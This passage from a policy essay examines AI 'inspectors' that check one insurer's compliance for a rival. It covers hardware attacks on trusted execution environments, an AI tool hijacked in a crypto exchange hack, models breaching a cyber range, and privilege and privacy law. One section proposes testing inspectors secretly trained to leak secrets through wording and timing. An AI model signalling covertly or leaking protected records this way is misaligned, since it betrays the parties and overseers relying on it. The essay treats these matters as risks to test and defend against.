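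Other attacks don't require tampering with the memory hardware. AMD's chips keep a table of who may use each part of memory. In *Mior* (2026), researchers diverted data meant for this table to a graphics card, which left part of the table blank. They could then read and change protected memory, and the attack worked in all 1,000 attempts, according to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026). They also falsified a malicious program's attestation so that it described a harmless program. The attacker must control the server's basic start-up software and the software that manages its virtual machines, as a host does.

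An attack called TDXRay might let the host reconstruct A's emails as the inspector reads them. A language model first looks up each piece of text in a table, and the host can watch which parts of the table it uses. *OTRO* (2026) reports that this was enough to reconstruct users' prompts with over 90% similarity, even though the memory stayed encrypted.

The manufacturers have mostly declined to address physical attacks. Intel repeats in *TEE.fail* (2025) that its technology is not meant to stop them, and AMD says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no fix. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel told them an update could not repair the memory encryption on existing chips. AMD did issue fixes, in *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*, for one physical attack that it considered out of scope. It has also produced fixes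 for *Mior* and planned to send them to server makers in December 2026.

*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes how researchers used software alone to extract a root secret from an older AMD server chip. If A had done this before the agreement, later updates would not undo the theft, and a signature from that chip would be poor evidence of anything.

### Who holds the machine

AMD's design guards against the company that runs the server's software but assumes that whoever physically hosts the server won't tamper with it, as *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026) points out. The same company often does both. The choice of host therefore determines which insurer is at risk. If B hosts the inspector, it could steal A's records. If A hosts it, A could forge a "compliant" verdict.

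A guarded commercial data centre is safer than either insurer's premises, because a stranger would struggle to reach the machine. But De Meulemeester and colleagues warn of technicians with access to the racks, tampering during delivery, and governments that order the owner to let them in. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, by an engineer whose company builds on this hardware, argues that such an order is harder to detect than physical tampering. Attaching a device to a guarded server involves several people who might talk, whereas a customer may never hear about a secret legal demand.

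B would also need to know that the signature came from the guarded machine. Chuang and colleagues suggest accepting only particular chips known to be in secure places. A has a similar problem when it sends its records. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that attackers can divert a connection from a genuine protected machine to a compromised one without the sender noticing. Researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented the attack. A could avoid the problem by carrying its records into the room on a drive.

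Baker and colleagues propose small computing clusters that both sides physically secure. This would suit A and B because an inspection could take only a few hours, so guards from both insurers could watch the machines throughout and then destroy the memory. They would need to have guarded the chips since purchase, because a key stolen before the inspection would still work.

### The inspector as a target for hackers

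Outsiders would want A's records too, and an AI that can already search them would be a convenient way to get them. In late October 2026 hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, and the FBI blamed North Korea, according to The Record (2026). Futurism (2026) reported that Binance's investigation found months of preparation, including sham job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026), the security executive Ori Segal argued that the only new part of the attack was the use of Binance's own AI tool.

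Breaking in is also becoming cheap. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (2026) describes a test in which two OpenAI models attacked a hardened imitation of a company network. Both succeeded without help in every completed run, at a median cost of $168 for the newer model. Breaking into a real network would be harder, because in the test the models' safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start.

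A's own network holds the same records all year, so hackers could attack A directly. The inspector adds little risk if it has no network connection and keeps A's records for one day a quarter. The added risk is much larger if one company inspects 100 insurers and stores all their records in one place.

### Price-fixing through a shared reader

Customers also have reason to worry about what rivals learn from each other. In August 2024 the US Justice Department and several states sued RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. They alleged that competing landlords gave RealPage private lease data, which it used to help them align their rents. RealPage denied wrongdoing. In November 2025 the Department proposed a settlement under which the software would stop using rivals' private data to recommend rents, and any private data used to train its models would have to be at least a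 year old.

An inspector would give no advice on prices, but it could help a cartel by catching members who break their agreement. Firms that fix prices have trouble trusting each other because each can gain by secretly undercutting the rest. Suppose insurers A and B secretly agreed never to discount a premium by more than 5%, with the same scores as in the simple game. An inspector that caught more than a third of violations would make that pact worth keeping, without either insurer having to see the other's prices. Forethought's warning about price-fixing therefore applies even to an inspector that leaks nothing.

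Honest questions could also make the insurers more alike. If the inspector expected a real decision-maker to reject about one recommendation in twelve, managers at both companies might aim for that rate, and customers would find it harder to escape a strict insurer by switching.

A and B could reduce these risks by removing premiums from the records and asking only who made each decision. They could also give their questions to the antitrust authorities, who could use remote attestation to check that the inspector had no other instructions. The authorities would not need to see any of the records.

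### Trying to steal planted secrets

Researchers could measure how much verdicts leak by hiding a random secret, such as a fraud threshold with 100 possible values, in each of 300 mock archives. Attackers would see 20 verdicts on each archive, as B would over five years, and then guess the secret. By luck alone, they would guess about three correctly, and they would get seven or more only about 3% of the time. If they guessed 30 correctly, the verdicts would have improved their chances tenfold.

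Some attackers should choose each question after seeing the previous verdict, while others fix all their questions in advance. Some should receive noisy verdicts or short reasons. Another team should secretly train some inspectors to signal through wording and timing, so that the test covers those leaks too. Duddu and He's experiments are a useful start, but their attackers could ask for free text, which makes stealing a secret much easier.

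If attackers with fixed questions guessed only three secrets, even with a corrupted inspector, their true success rate would probably be below 2.6%. A could then accept quarterly verdicts with little worry about exposing a secret of that kind. If giving short reasons with the verdicts raised the rate sharply, A and B would have to show the reasons only to someone they both trusted, not to each other.

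## Contesting a verdict whose evidence stays secret

An inspector's verdict is harder to contest when the inspector reveals less of its evidence. If the inspector finds insurer A "not compliant", A can read all of its million records, but it does not know which ones counted against it or why. If the inspector finds A "compliant" and insurer B doubts it, B cannot see A's records and can only repeat its suspicion.

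Courts have long dealt with the first complaint, because governments sometimes rely on evidence they will not show to the person they accuse. In those cases the secrets belong to the government, but here they belong to A, the accused, so the inspector could show A the evidence without exposing A's business to anyone else. It would need to hide only its own methods and the names of any employees who had reported A.

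### Closed hearings and the gist of the case

In some British national security cases, a judge hears secret evidence without the accused or his lawyers in the room. A special advocate, a lawyer with security clearance, sees the evidence and argues on the accused's behalf. After seeing it, the advocate needs the court's permission to communicate with him.

The leading ruling is the House of Lords' *Secretary of State for the Home Department v AF* (2009), usually called *AF (No 3)*. It concerned three men under control orders, which restricted the liberty of people the government suspected of involvement in terrorism. A judge had found that the essence of the case against one of them, AF, was in the secret material, and that AF did not know what that case was.

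The Lords held that an accused person must know the gist of the allegations, meaning enough to give his advocate useful instructions. For example, a man accused of attending a training camp can offer an alibi if he knows the alleged place and dates. The accused need not know further details or the sources. But if he hears only general assertions, and the case depends decisively on secret evidence, the hearing is unfair however strong that evidence is.

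If the accused is not told the gist of the evidence, an advocate can still look for contradictions and suggest innocent explanations, but cannot supply a fact that only the accused knows. In the imagined inspection of A, one manager approved 120 denials within minutes because she had made her decisions two days earlier. A lawyer who could not speak to anyone at A might never have thought of that explanation.

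Although Lord Phillips, who gave the leading opinion, believed that good judges and advocates could have managed without this rule at little risk of unjust results, he saw strong reasons for it, including the resentment people feel when they cannot influence a decision against them. Resentment would matter even more between governments, because a government that could not answer an accusation might abandon the agreement even if the accusation was true.

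Special advocates are among the system's sharpest critics. Angus McCullough, who had represented one of the three men, wrote in UK Human Rights Blog's *The Special Advocate* (2023) that he would take no new cases because official neglect was making secret hearings even less fair. According to UK Human Rights Blog's *Secret Justice* (2024), 25 special advocates, most of those practising, told the attorney general in April 2024 that they could not in good conscience accept new appointments. They complained that they lacked support and that the government had not answered a review published in 2022.

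The UK Government then replied that closed hearings properly balance open justice against national security. UK Human Rights Blog (2024) reported in July that the government had rejected 4 of the review's 20 recommendations, including one on letting special advocates attend mediation, and that the refusals continued. The Society of Conservative Lawyers distinguishes the unfairness built into secret hearings from the unfairness caused by neglecting the advocates, which is avoidable. If A and B use such advocates, they should agree at the start to pay for the advocates' staff and training.

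### What other accused parties received

In October 2001 the UN Security Council's sanctions committee listed Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, as an associate of Osama bin Laden, and the EU froze his funds. At first he received no evidence or reasons, according to Carter-Ruck's *Sheikh Yassin Abdullah Kadi Press Release 18 July 2013* (2013). After he won a case in 2008, the European Commission gave him the UN's summary of reasons and kept him on the list, though it had no evidence beyond that summary.

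Kadi won again in 2013. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that he was entitled to at least the summary, and that once he disputed the reasons, the authority had to substantiate them. According to *Commission v. Kadi*, most of the reasons were detailed enough for Kadi to respond to, but nobody had produced evidence to support them. An authority may sometimes keep evidence from the accused but not from the court, which must then consider whether the evidence deserves less weight because the accused could not answer it. European Sanctions' *The ECJ’s judgment in Kadi II* (2013) points out that the court gave the accused no part in deciding whether the secrecy is justified.

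Much like the Commission, B would be punishing A based on a conclusion that someone else had reached from evidence B had never seen. A and B could follow the court by requiring the inspector to support each disputed finding with specific records, and dropping any finding it could not support.

In American criminal cases, the Classified Information Procedures Act of 1980 lets a judge allow prosecutors to replace a classified document with a summary, or with a statement admitting the facts it would tend to prove. At trial, the substitute must leave the defendant with substantially the same ability to defend himself. If no substitute is good enough and the government still refuses to disclose the document, the judge can exclude testimony or dismiss charges. Defence lawyers object that, before trial, prosecutors can argue privately to the judge for a substitute, so the judge may not realise how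 much a missing detail would have helped the defence.

Companies have fewer protections. In 2012 President Barack Obama ordered Ralls, an American company with Chinese owners, to give up four wind farm projects in Oregon. He acted on the advice of the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign takeovers for security risks. Ralls could present its own evidence but saw none of the government's. In *Ralls v CFIUS* (Henderson, 2014), an appeals court held that the company had a right to see the unclassified evidence and rebut it.

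Ralls then received the unclassified documents, and the government claimed privilege over parts of only two, according to Mayer Brown (2014). Morgan Lewis' *DC Circuit Decision in Ralls Corp v CFIUS May Provide a Peek* calls the ruling very narrow, because classified evidence stays secret and a company still cannot challenge the president's finding that it poses a threat. fDi Intelligence reported that the case ended in a settlement that let Ralls choose who bought the wind farms but left much else unchanged. Seeing the case against you does not guarantee a different decision. After his first victory, Kadi likewise got the reasons but stayed on the list.

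### Explaining an automated decision without giving away trade secrets

B's position is closer to that of an Austrian customer who was refused a €10-a-month mobile phone contract based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. When she asked how the assessment worked, Dun & Bradstreet cited trade secrets. It did tell her that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting", and the score it sent her suggested that her credit was very good.

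The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in her favour in February 2025, as its *Automated credit assessment* (2025) summarises. People have a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles that a company actually applied to their data, in terms that let them contest the result. A formula would not be enough, but telling the customer how different data about her would have changed the outcome might be. If the score she received differed from the one behind the refusal, the company would have to explain the difference.

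In the Dun & Bradstreet case, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that a company claiming trade secrets must show them to a regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see. The ruling did not order Dun & Bradstreet to hand its trade secrets to the customer. It also ruled out national laws that deny access as a general rule whenever trade secrets are at stake.

Neither insurer could rely on this ruling against the other, because the EU's privacy law protects people, not companies. But they could copy the ruling's approach by letting a neutral person, rather than A, decide how much B may know.

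They could also use the form of explanation the court suggested. The inspector might tell A, "Without the director's message of 12 May, the verdict would have been 'could not determine'." A second run without that message could confirm this, so nobody would have to trust the inspector's account of its own reasoning. But a cheat could also learn from this explanation which message not to write next time.

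### An appeal procedure for A and B

Suppose the inspector provisionally finds that A has broken the agreement. The appeal could work as follows:

| Step | What A learns | What B learns | What anyone else learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The inspector privately gives A the gist | The team, the dates and the promise A allegedly broke | Nothing | Nothing |
| 2. A has ten days to add evidence | Nothing new | Nothing | The inspector reads the new evidence |
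| 3. A second inspector, from another developer, reads everything afresh | Whether the two inspectors agree | Nothing | Nothing |
| 4. Three people whom both insurers have cleared read the disputed files | The decision and brief reasons | Nothing | The panel learns what those files contain |
| 5. The final verdict goes out | The verdict | The verdict | Nothing |

B would receive the verdict on the same day each quarter, perhaps 60 days after the quarter ended, whether or not A had appealed. Otherwise B could infer from a delay that A was in trouble. But a cheat would keep its advantage for up to two months longer.

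In the first step, A might learn that a manager on a particular team allegedly approved 120 denials one Thursday without deciding them herself. A could ask her and find the notes she had written on Tuesday. The daily hashes would show that the notes existed before the accusation. Anything A wrote afterwards should count for much less as evidence.

The second inspector should not see the first one's findings, because it might just repeat them. The panel would start with the records that either inspector cited and those A added. If there were 350 of these, each member could read them in about six hours and would see less than 0.04% of A's records. The panel would also need the power to request more records, because an innocent explanation might be in a file that neither inspector cited.

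If an employee had told the inspector about the director's order, even the gist of her account might identify her. A and B could adopt the British rule, so that no verdict depends decisively on evidence whose gist A has not heard. To protect her, the inspector would then have to find other evidence or drop the point, and some cheats would escape as a result.

### What reasons could teach a cheat

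A guilty insurer already knows what it did, but it wants to know how the inspector caught it. If A learns that the inspector noticed a manager because he approved 350 recommendations in a row, it can have him reject one in twelve next quarter, chosen from claims that don't matter. It could also commit a minor breach of the agreement on purpose to see what the inspector noticed, especially if the penalty was small.

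Giving A only the gist limits this, because A learns what the inspector believes happened but not how the inspector found out. A could also send its own special advocate, who would see the full reasons but could not pass them on. But the advocate would be less able than A's staff to find innocent explanations, because the staff know the files far better. Honest insurers benefit most from full reasons, so A and B might reserve the advocate for cases where giving A the full reasons would expose a method the inspector could not easily replace.

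### When the second inspector repeats the mistake

Suppose 20 of 100 insurers like A are cheating. At the error rates assumed earlier, the inspector accuses 16 of them and four honest insurers. All 20 accused insurers appeal. If the second inspector has the same error rates but makes independent mistakes, it clears about seven of them, roughly three of which are cheating. A favorable second opinion alone should therefore not end the case.

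If the panel hears those seven cases and is right nine times in ten, it greatly reduces wrongful accusations while letting very few more cheats escape. On average, fewer than one honest insurer is still wrongly accused, and nearly 16 cheats are still caught.

But AI models from different companies often make the same mistakes. If the second inspector repeated half of the first one's wrongful accusations, two honest insurers would never reach the panel. A should therefore be able to appeal to the panel even when both inspectors accuse it. Guilty insurers would appeal too, and if the panel heard all 20 cases, it would wrongly clear one or two of them. Charging a fee, refunded if the appeal succeeds, would discourage appeals from insurers that know they are guilty.

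### B's doubts about a panel and a clean verdict

B would not see any part of an appeal. If the panel cleared A, B would receive the verdict "compliant" without learning that an inspector had found otherwise. B might suspect that the panel had grown too friendly with A. Critics sometimes suspect the same of special masters and auditors.

B could choose one of the panel's three members, A could choose another, and those two members could choose the third. The panel could also publish how often it overturned verdicts across many pairs of insurers, without naming the insurers. The figure would reveal too much if it covered only two insurers, and two governments would have no larger group to keep them anonymous.

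A clean verdict is harder to contest, because there are no disputed files for the panel to read. B might have clues, such as a tip from one of A's former employees or a run of complaints from A's customers. Those would give the second inspector and the panel somewhere to start. Without them, the panel could only read a random sample, which would probably miss cheating by a single manager.

B could have a special advocate too, who would search A's records for evidence of cheating, argue the case to the panel and tell B nothing. The ban on talking to the client would do less harm here than in a British court, because a terrorism suspect may know the fact that clears him, while B knows very little about what happened inside A. But the advocate would learn A's secrets and remember them, so A would want a say in who is chosen.

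B should have perhaps two challenges a year and pay the costs of those it loses. With unlimited challenges, it could tie up A's staff or try to learn A's secrets. After a failed challenge, B would have a second verdict of "compliant" but still no evidence it could check. No appeal can fix that while A's files stay secret, so the agreement should also let B leave after reasonable notice.

### Measuring whether appeals work

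The first thing to measure would be how often people overturn the inspector's verdicts, though a low rate would be ambiguous. If a fifth of accusations were wrong and the panel always recognised them, there would be only about a 1% chance that the first 20 appeals would all fail. Twenty failed appeals would therefore suggest either that the inspector was more accurate than expected or that the panel was approving its verdicts whether or not they were right.

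Researchers could find out which by falsely accusing some of the honest small claims teams from the earlier experiments. They would give one group of accused teams only the verdict, another the gist and a third the full reasons, then count how many in each group cleared their names. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 30% to 50% in the share that did, they would need about 93 false accusations in each group. They should also accuse some guilty teams, and see whether those given full reasons were harder to catch in the next round.

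The teams should have real money at stake, so that researchers could also see whether the losers paid the penalty or quit. If teams that heard the gist and still lost were much more willing to pay than teams that heard only "not compliant", giving reasons would be worthwhile even if it rarely changed a verdict. The test should also cover teams in B's position, which would have to keep honoring their own promise after losing a challenge. The results would be less informative about governments, which can refuse a penalty because no court can force them to accept it.

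## Legal limits on reading employee messages and privileged records

Insurer A needs the legal right to open its files before any inspection. Its million records include managers' private remarks, customers' medical histories and letters from its lawyers, and different laws protect each. Owning the computers does not always entitle A to show their contents to an inspector that answers partly to B.

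### Employees' messages

The leading European case is *Bărbulescu v. Romania*. A Romanian company asked a sales engineer, Bogdan Bărbulescu, to open a Yahoo Messenger account for customer enquiries. The company banned personal use of its equipment, recorded his messages for just over a week in 2007, and dismissed him after finding messages to his brother and fiancée. In 2017 the European Court of Human Rights ruled, by 11 votes to 6, that Romania's courts had failed to protect his private life and correspondence. He knew about the ban, but the company had apparently not warned him that it might read his messages.

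The court told national judges to consider:

- whether the employer gave clear notice of the monitoring beforehand;
- how much it monitored, whether it read the messages or only logged them, and how many people saw the results;
- whether it had a good enough reason, which must be weightier for reading messages than for logging them;
- whether something less intrusive would have worked;
- what happened to the employee as a result;
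- what safeguards the employee had.

An AI inspector does well on some of these points, because no person sees the messages and A can warn its staff in advance, but it reads everything, which counts against it on the amount of monitoring. A would have a better case if the inspector began with approval logs and opened private chats only to follow a lead, though the inspector might then miss the most revealing message.

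Under the GDPR, A would also need a lawful ground for the inspection. Employees' consent is a weak ground, because few people feel free to refuse their employer. A would probably have to show that it had a legitimate interest, that the reading was necessary, and that employees' rights did not outweigh that interest. The law covers anything done to personal data "whether or not by automated means", including consulting and erasing it. A machine that deletes what it reads is therefore still processing the data, though the deletion should count in A's favour when a regulator weighs the intrusion.

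If A had offices in Germany, its works council, which employees elect, would also have a say. German employers need the council's agreement to introduce technology that can monitor staff's behaviour or performance. If the two sides cannot agree, a conciliation board decides. A council would probably want A to promise never to use an inspection to discipline anyone.

American federal law gives employers much more freedom. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 makes it a crime to access stored messages without authorisation, but exempts whoever provides the message service. In *Fraser v. Nationwide* (2003), an appeals court held that this exemption let an insurer search an agent's emails on its own server. The exemption does not cover personal accounts. In 2008 a federal court in New York found that a fitness company had broken the law by reading a former employee's Hotmail, using a password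 saved on one of the company's computers. A would need its managers' consent to access their personal accounts. Some states, including New York, also require employers to notify employees of monitoring.

### Why showing a lawyer's letter to one outsider can expose it to all

In the United States, letters from A's lawyers are a harder problem. Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer for legal advice. A client who voluntarily shows such a letter to an outsider generally waives the privilege against other people too. If A let B's inspector read a letter about how far managers could rely on the AI, customers suing over denied claims might demand it as well.

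Selective waiver would avoid this by letting a client show a document to one outsider and keep it privileged against everyone else. A federal appeals court accepted the idea in 1978, but nine others had rejected it by 2012, when the court in *In re Pacific Pictures Corporation* (O'Scannlain, 2012) became the tenth. The case arose from a long fight over the rights to Superman. A lawyer took files from Marc Toberoff, a producer who worked with the heirs of Superman's creators, and sent them to DC Comics. Toberoff asked prosecutors to investigate and gave them the files. The prosecutors had promised not to share the files outside government unless the law or a court required it. DC Comics then demanded everything he had given them, and the court ruled in its favor.

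O'Scannlain reasoned that the privilege exists to encourage frankness with lawyers, whereas selective waiver only encourages people to cooperate with the government. A promise of confidentiality made after the advice was given doesn't encourage that frankness either. At least two other appeals courts had left open the possibility of selective waiver where there is such a promise, but none had formally adopted the rule.

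A also could not argue that its contract with B forced it to open the letters. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology made a similar argument after giving privileged papers to a Defense Department audit agency. An appeals court held that MIT had disclosed the papers voluntarily, even if it had made that choice when it became a defence contractor, according to Mondaq's *Disclosure of Privileged Communications and Work Product to Regulators*.

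Under Federal Rule of Evidence 502(d), a federal court may order that a disclosure connected with the lawsuit before it does not waive privilege, and the order binds other federal and state courts. Crowell & Moring's *Court Invokes FRE 502(d) to Permit Intentional Production of Privileged Materials* (2012) describes one such order, which let a company knowingly hand over files it considered privileged. But A and B have no lawsuit, and if they invented one to get an order, a judge could dismiss it because federal courts hear only real disputes. Congress also stated that the rule was not a basis for agreeing to selective waiver. McGuireWoods' *The Strange History of Rule 502 and Selective Waivers* notes that this history fits the rule's wording awkwardly.

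### The exception for bank supervisors

Congress has made an exception for banks. Under *12 U.S.C. § 1828*, anyone who gives information to a bank supervisor in the course of supervision keeps any privilege over it against everyone else. The protection, which dates from 2006, covers only the types of supervisor that Congress listed, so Congress had to amend it in 2012 to add the new Consumer Financial Protection Bureau.

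Bank supervisors can interview a bank's own lawyers in full and examine their records, according to JD Supra's *What's Privilege Got to Do With It*. The U.S. Code's *Disclosure of information from a bank examination report* makes it a crime for an examiner to reveal borrowers' names without permission, punishable by a fine, up to a year in prison, or both. Congress would have to apply a similar penalty to the people who run an AI inspector.

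Supervisors and some law firms disagree about whether supervisors can force a bank to hand over privileged files. Supervisors say their power to examine a bank covers all its records. *Banking Regulators’ Examination Authority Does Not Override Attorney-Client Privilege*, by Cleary Gottlieb and six other law firms, argues that only an explicit law could override the privilege. These firms advise banks, so they have an interest in the answer, but the Federal Reserve itself said in 1997 that courts would have to decide. The 2006 law doesn't settle the question because it covers only what happens after a bank hands files over.

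### Rulings on AI tools in 2026

In 2026, American judges began to decide whether people lose legal protection by sharing material with an AI. The strictest ruling came from Rakoff (2026), a federal judge in New York, in *United States v. Heppner*. Bradley Heppner, an executive facing a fraud investigation, had used Anthropic's Claude to prepare reports on his possible defence. The FBI seized about 31 documents recording these exchanges, and Heppner claimed privilege over them.

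Rakoff rejected the claim. Claude is not a lawyer, and Heppner's lawyers had not told him to use it. The chats were also not confidential, because Anthropic's privacy policy let the company collect them, train on them and disclose them to others. Heppner had also typed in information from his lawyers. Even if that information had been privileged, he gave up the protection by sharing it with Claude, as he would have by telling any other outsider.

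That last point is the most worrying for A, whose letters start out privileged. But much of the reasoning depended on Heppner's use of a consumer service that kept what he wrote, and a sealed inspector would keep nothing. Squire Patton Boggs' *Recent Federal Court Decision Highlights Privilege Risks of Consumer AI Use* (2026) notes that the decision did not address business-grade tools with stronger protections. Rakoff also suggested that Claude might arguably have counted as the lawyers' agent if Heppner's lawyers had directed him to use it.

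Four civil rulings went the other way, but they concerned work product, meaning material that someone prepares for a lawsuit. People lose that protection only by disclosing the material to an opponent or making it much more likely that an opponent will get it. Lee, Ryan and colleagues (2026), in *When Your Litigation Team Uses ChatGPT*, describe the cases:

| Case | What the judge protected | Limits |
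|---|---|---|
| *Warner v. Gilbarco* (Michigan, February) | AI materials of a woman representing herself | The judge treated AI as a tool, not an opponent |
| *Morgan v. V2X* (Colorado, March) | A litigant's AI-assisted analysis | Confidential files may go only to tools whose provider is barred by contract from training on or disclosing them |
| *Tate v. Legacy* (Texas, June) | A company's ChatGPT conversations | The company had to hand over pages that were not work product and list the other side's documents it had shared |
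| *Assini v. Hayward* (New York, June) | A man's whole ChatGPT account, which his opponents had sought from OpenAI | He was representing himself |

In December a federal judge in Kansas held that giving an AI agent access to files counted as submitting them to it, according to Robinson (2026), in *Kansas court says an AI agent's folder access was submission*. Alan Tillman, whom Airbnb was suing over a trademark, had kept Airbnb's confidential files on his own drive but let an agent open them. He said he had uploaded nothing. The decision depended on the wording of a court order, not on privilege. The order required Tillman to certify that he could delete the files from the tool, that no unauthorised person could reach them, and that the tool was secure. He admitted that he could not vouch for the provider's backups. A sealed environment with remote attestation could give A much better evidence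 on all three points.

### Whether a machine that forgets has been told anything

None of these judges had to decide whether a lawyer's letter stays privileged after a sealed machine reads it, reports a verdict and erases its copy. The best argument for keeping the privilege is that no person has learned what the letter says. Companies already store privileged email on other firms' servers without losing the privilege, and the judge in *Assini* compared using an AI to cloud storage.

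But a storage company works for A and reports nothing about the contents. The inspector reads the letter so that it can report a conclusion to A's rival, B. If the letter decided the verdict, B has learned something from it, however little. A judge might care more about that disclosure than about the machine's memory. Lawyers also disagree about whether an AI is a tool or more like a listener. NDNY Federal Court Bar Association's *Gen-AI Functions as an Interlocutor* defends Rakoff's ruling against an article co-written by Bridget Mary McCormack, who heads the American Arbitration Association.

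A could also endanger its privilege by telling a jury that an inspector had found it "compliant", because a customer could then argue that A must reveal the files behind that finding. Even a court order under Rule 502(d) does not cover a party's use of its own documents to support its case, according to The Sedona Conference's *Rule 502(d) Orders*.

Having the inspector forget what it read also has a legal drawback. On December 3 the US attorney general told prosecutors to ask whether a company's records reliably show what its AI did, and whether a decision to have an AI provider store nothing was reasonable (Robinson, 2026, *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI*). The memo creates no new duties. A would still have its original records, but not the inspector's reasoning. *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (Minerva26,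 2026) describes a case in which a judge held that the AI prompts an expert's team used to choose her documents were part of the basis for her opinions. No complete record of those prompts existed. A and B could keep an encrypted log of the inspector's searches for a court to open, but the log would preserve some of what the inspector was meant to forget, and customers might ask for it.

### Customers, business partners and other countries

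If A sells health insurance, the US health privacy rules apply. They define disclosure to include "provision of access to" patients' information outside the organisation, so an inspection by an outside machine would count as disclosure even if the machine kept nothing. A may share records with contractors for auditing and compliance work, but compliance here normally means compliance with the law, not with a promise to a competitor. A must also share only the minimum necessary.

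For financial data, a 1999 federal law permits disclosure to "persons assessing the institution's compliance with industry standards". A pact between two insurers is hardly an industry standard, though one signed by 50 might be. A could also replace customers' names with consistent codes, so the inspector could still link the records of one claim. The law that restricts federal access to bank customers' records similarly exempts information that cannot be traced to a particular customer (*12 U.S.C. § 3413*).

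A has probably also promised confidentiality to hospitals, software suppliers and reinsurers. It would have to ask for their permission, change the contracts or leave those files out.

Sending records abroad raises further problems. The GDPR restricts transfers of personal data out of Europe, and letting someone in another country read the data remotely can count as a transfer. China forbids organisations from giving data stored there to foreign courts or law enforcement agencies without approval. A and B could avoid many of these problems by putting the inspector in the country where the records are, so that only the verdict crossed the border. Bank supervisors instead rely on promises of confidentiality. Under *12 USC 3109*, American supervisors must, where necessary, get a foreign authority to agree to keep information confidential before they share it.

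### Government files

An American official needs a security clearance, a signed non-disclosure agreement and a need to know before reading classified files. It is unclear how an AI could satisfy the first two, so the government would have to approve the system and everyone who maintained it. The verdict might also be classified, because it would reveal something to a foreign power about how the president makes decisions. If so, someone with authority would have to approve its release.

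Governments could try to make private companies accept inspection, but the US Constitution restricts searches. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court held that workplace safety inspectors generally need a warrant if the owner objects. The Court makes exceptions for closely regulated industries, but in 2015 it said it had recognised only four: liquor sales, gun dealing, mining and car scrapyards. In other industries, a business must usually have a chance to contest a demand for its records before it faces a penalty for refusing. A law that forced A to admit an inspector would probably need to give A that chance.

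The American law that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention also lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security. A similar exception in an agreement between the United States and China would let each government withhold its nuclear command files from inspectors, though these are the records the other most wants checked.

### What each route leaves unread at insurer A

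Suppose 30,000 of A's million records involve its lawyers. The table compares four ways A could handle them, leaving aside records on personal accounts.

| Route | Records left unread | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Contract and consent | None, if A opens everything | Customers may then be able to demand the lawyers' letters |
| Leaving out lawyers' files | 30,000 | A can hide messages among them |
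| A filter reviewer | Perhaps 18,000 | Both insurers have to trust the reviewer |
| A law like the one for banks | None | Congress would have to pass it |

After the MIT ruling, A's lawyers would probably advise against the first route. Withholding files is simple, but a director could get his 30 orders to managers withheld by copying a lawyer on each one. That would not make the orders privileged, but only someone who read them could tell. A random check of 300 withheld files would have a 26% chance of including at least one of the 30.

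American litigants keep a privilege log, which lists the date, sender and recipients of each document they withhold. The inspector could read A's log and notice that a director had written to 30 managers in one afternoon, copying the same lawyer each time. It could then ask to interview one of the managers, because privilege protects what people tell their lawyers but not the fact that a director gave an order.

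A filter reviewer would read the withheld files and return any that were not privileged to the inspector. At a minute each, this would take 500 hours. If 12,000 files went back, the inspector would still not read 18,000, or 1.8% of the total. A reviewer who worked for A's lawyers would be least likely to endanger the privilege, but B would have little reason to trust her. A's lawyers could instead direct a second AI to sort the files, and B could use remote attestation to check which program they had used. That arrangement would rely on Rakoff's passing remark about lawyers' agents, which no one has tested in this setting.

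For now, a log and a filter reviewer are probably the most that A can safely offer. A and B could also borrow a rule from the Justice Department, which in 2008 stopped rewarding companies for waiving privilege and now gives credit for disclosing the relevant facts. Under such a rule, B could not count a withheld letter against A, but A would have to supply the facts some other way.

### A test case or a new law

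An appeals court could settle much of this if a customer suing A demanded letters that a sealed inspector had read. The court would decide whether reading by a machine that keeps nothing counts as disclosure, and whether it matters that a rival receives the inspector's verdict. A would run a serious risk if the letters were important, so an insurer that wanted an answer should start with a few harmless ones. One ruling would bind only the federal courts in that region, and state courts apply their own privilege rules. The appeals courts had disagreed over selective waiver for about 31 years when O'Scannlain wrote.

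Congress could act faster by extending the bank rule to approved inspectors. It would have to specify who approves them, whether state courts must respect the law, and whether customers can use the verdict in their own lawsuits. It should also specify whether A can refuse to open its lawyers' files. Otherwise, insurers could end up in the same argument that banks have had with their supervisors for decades. If Congress did nothing and the courts held that machine reading is disclosure, sealed hardware would still protect A's secrets from B, but it would protect A's privilege no better than a human reviewer would.
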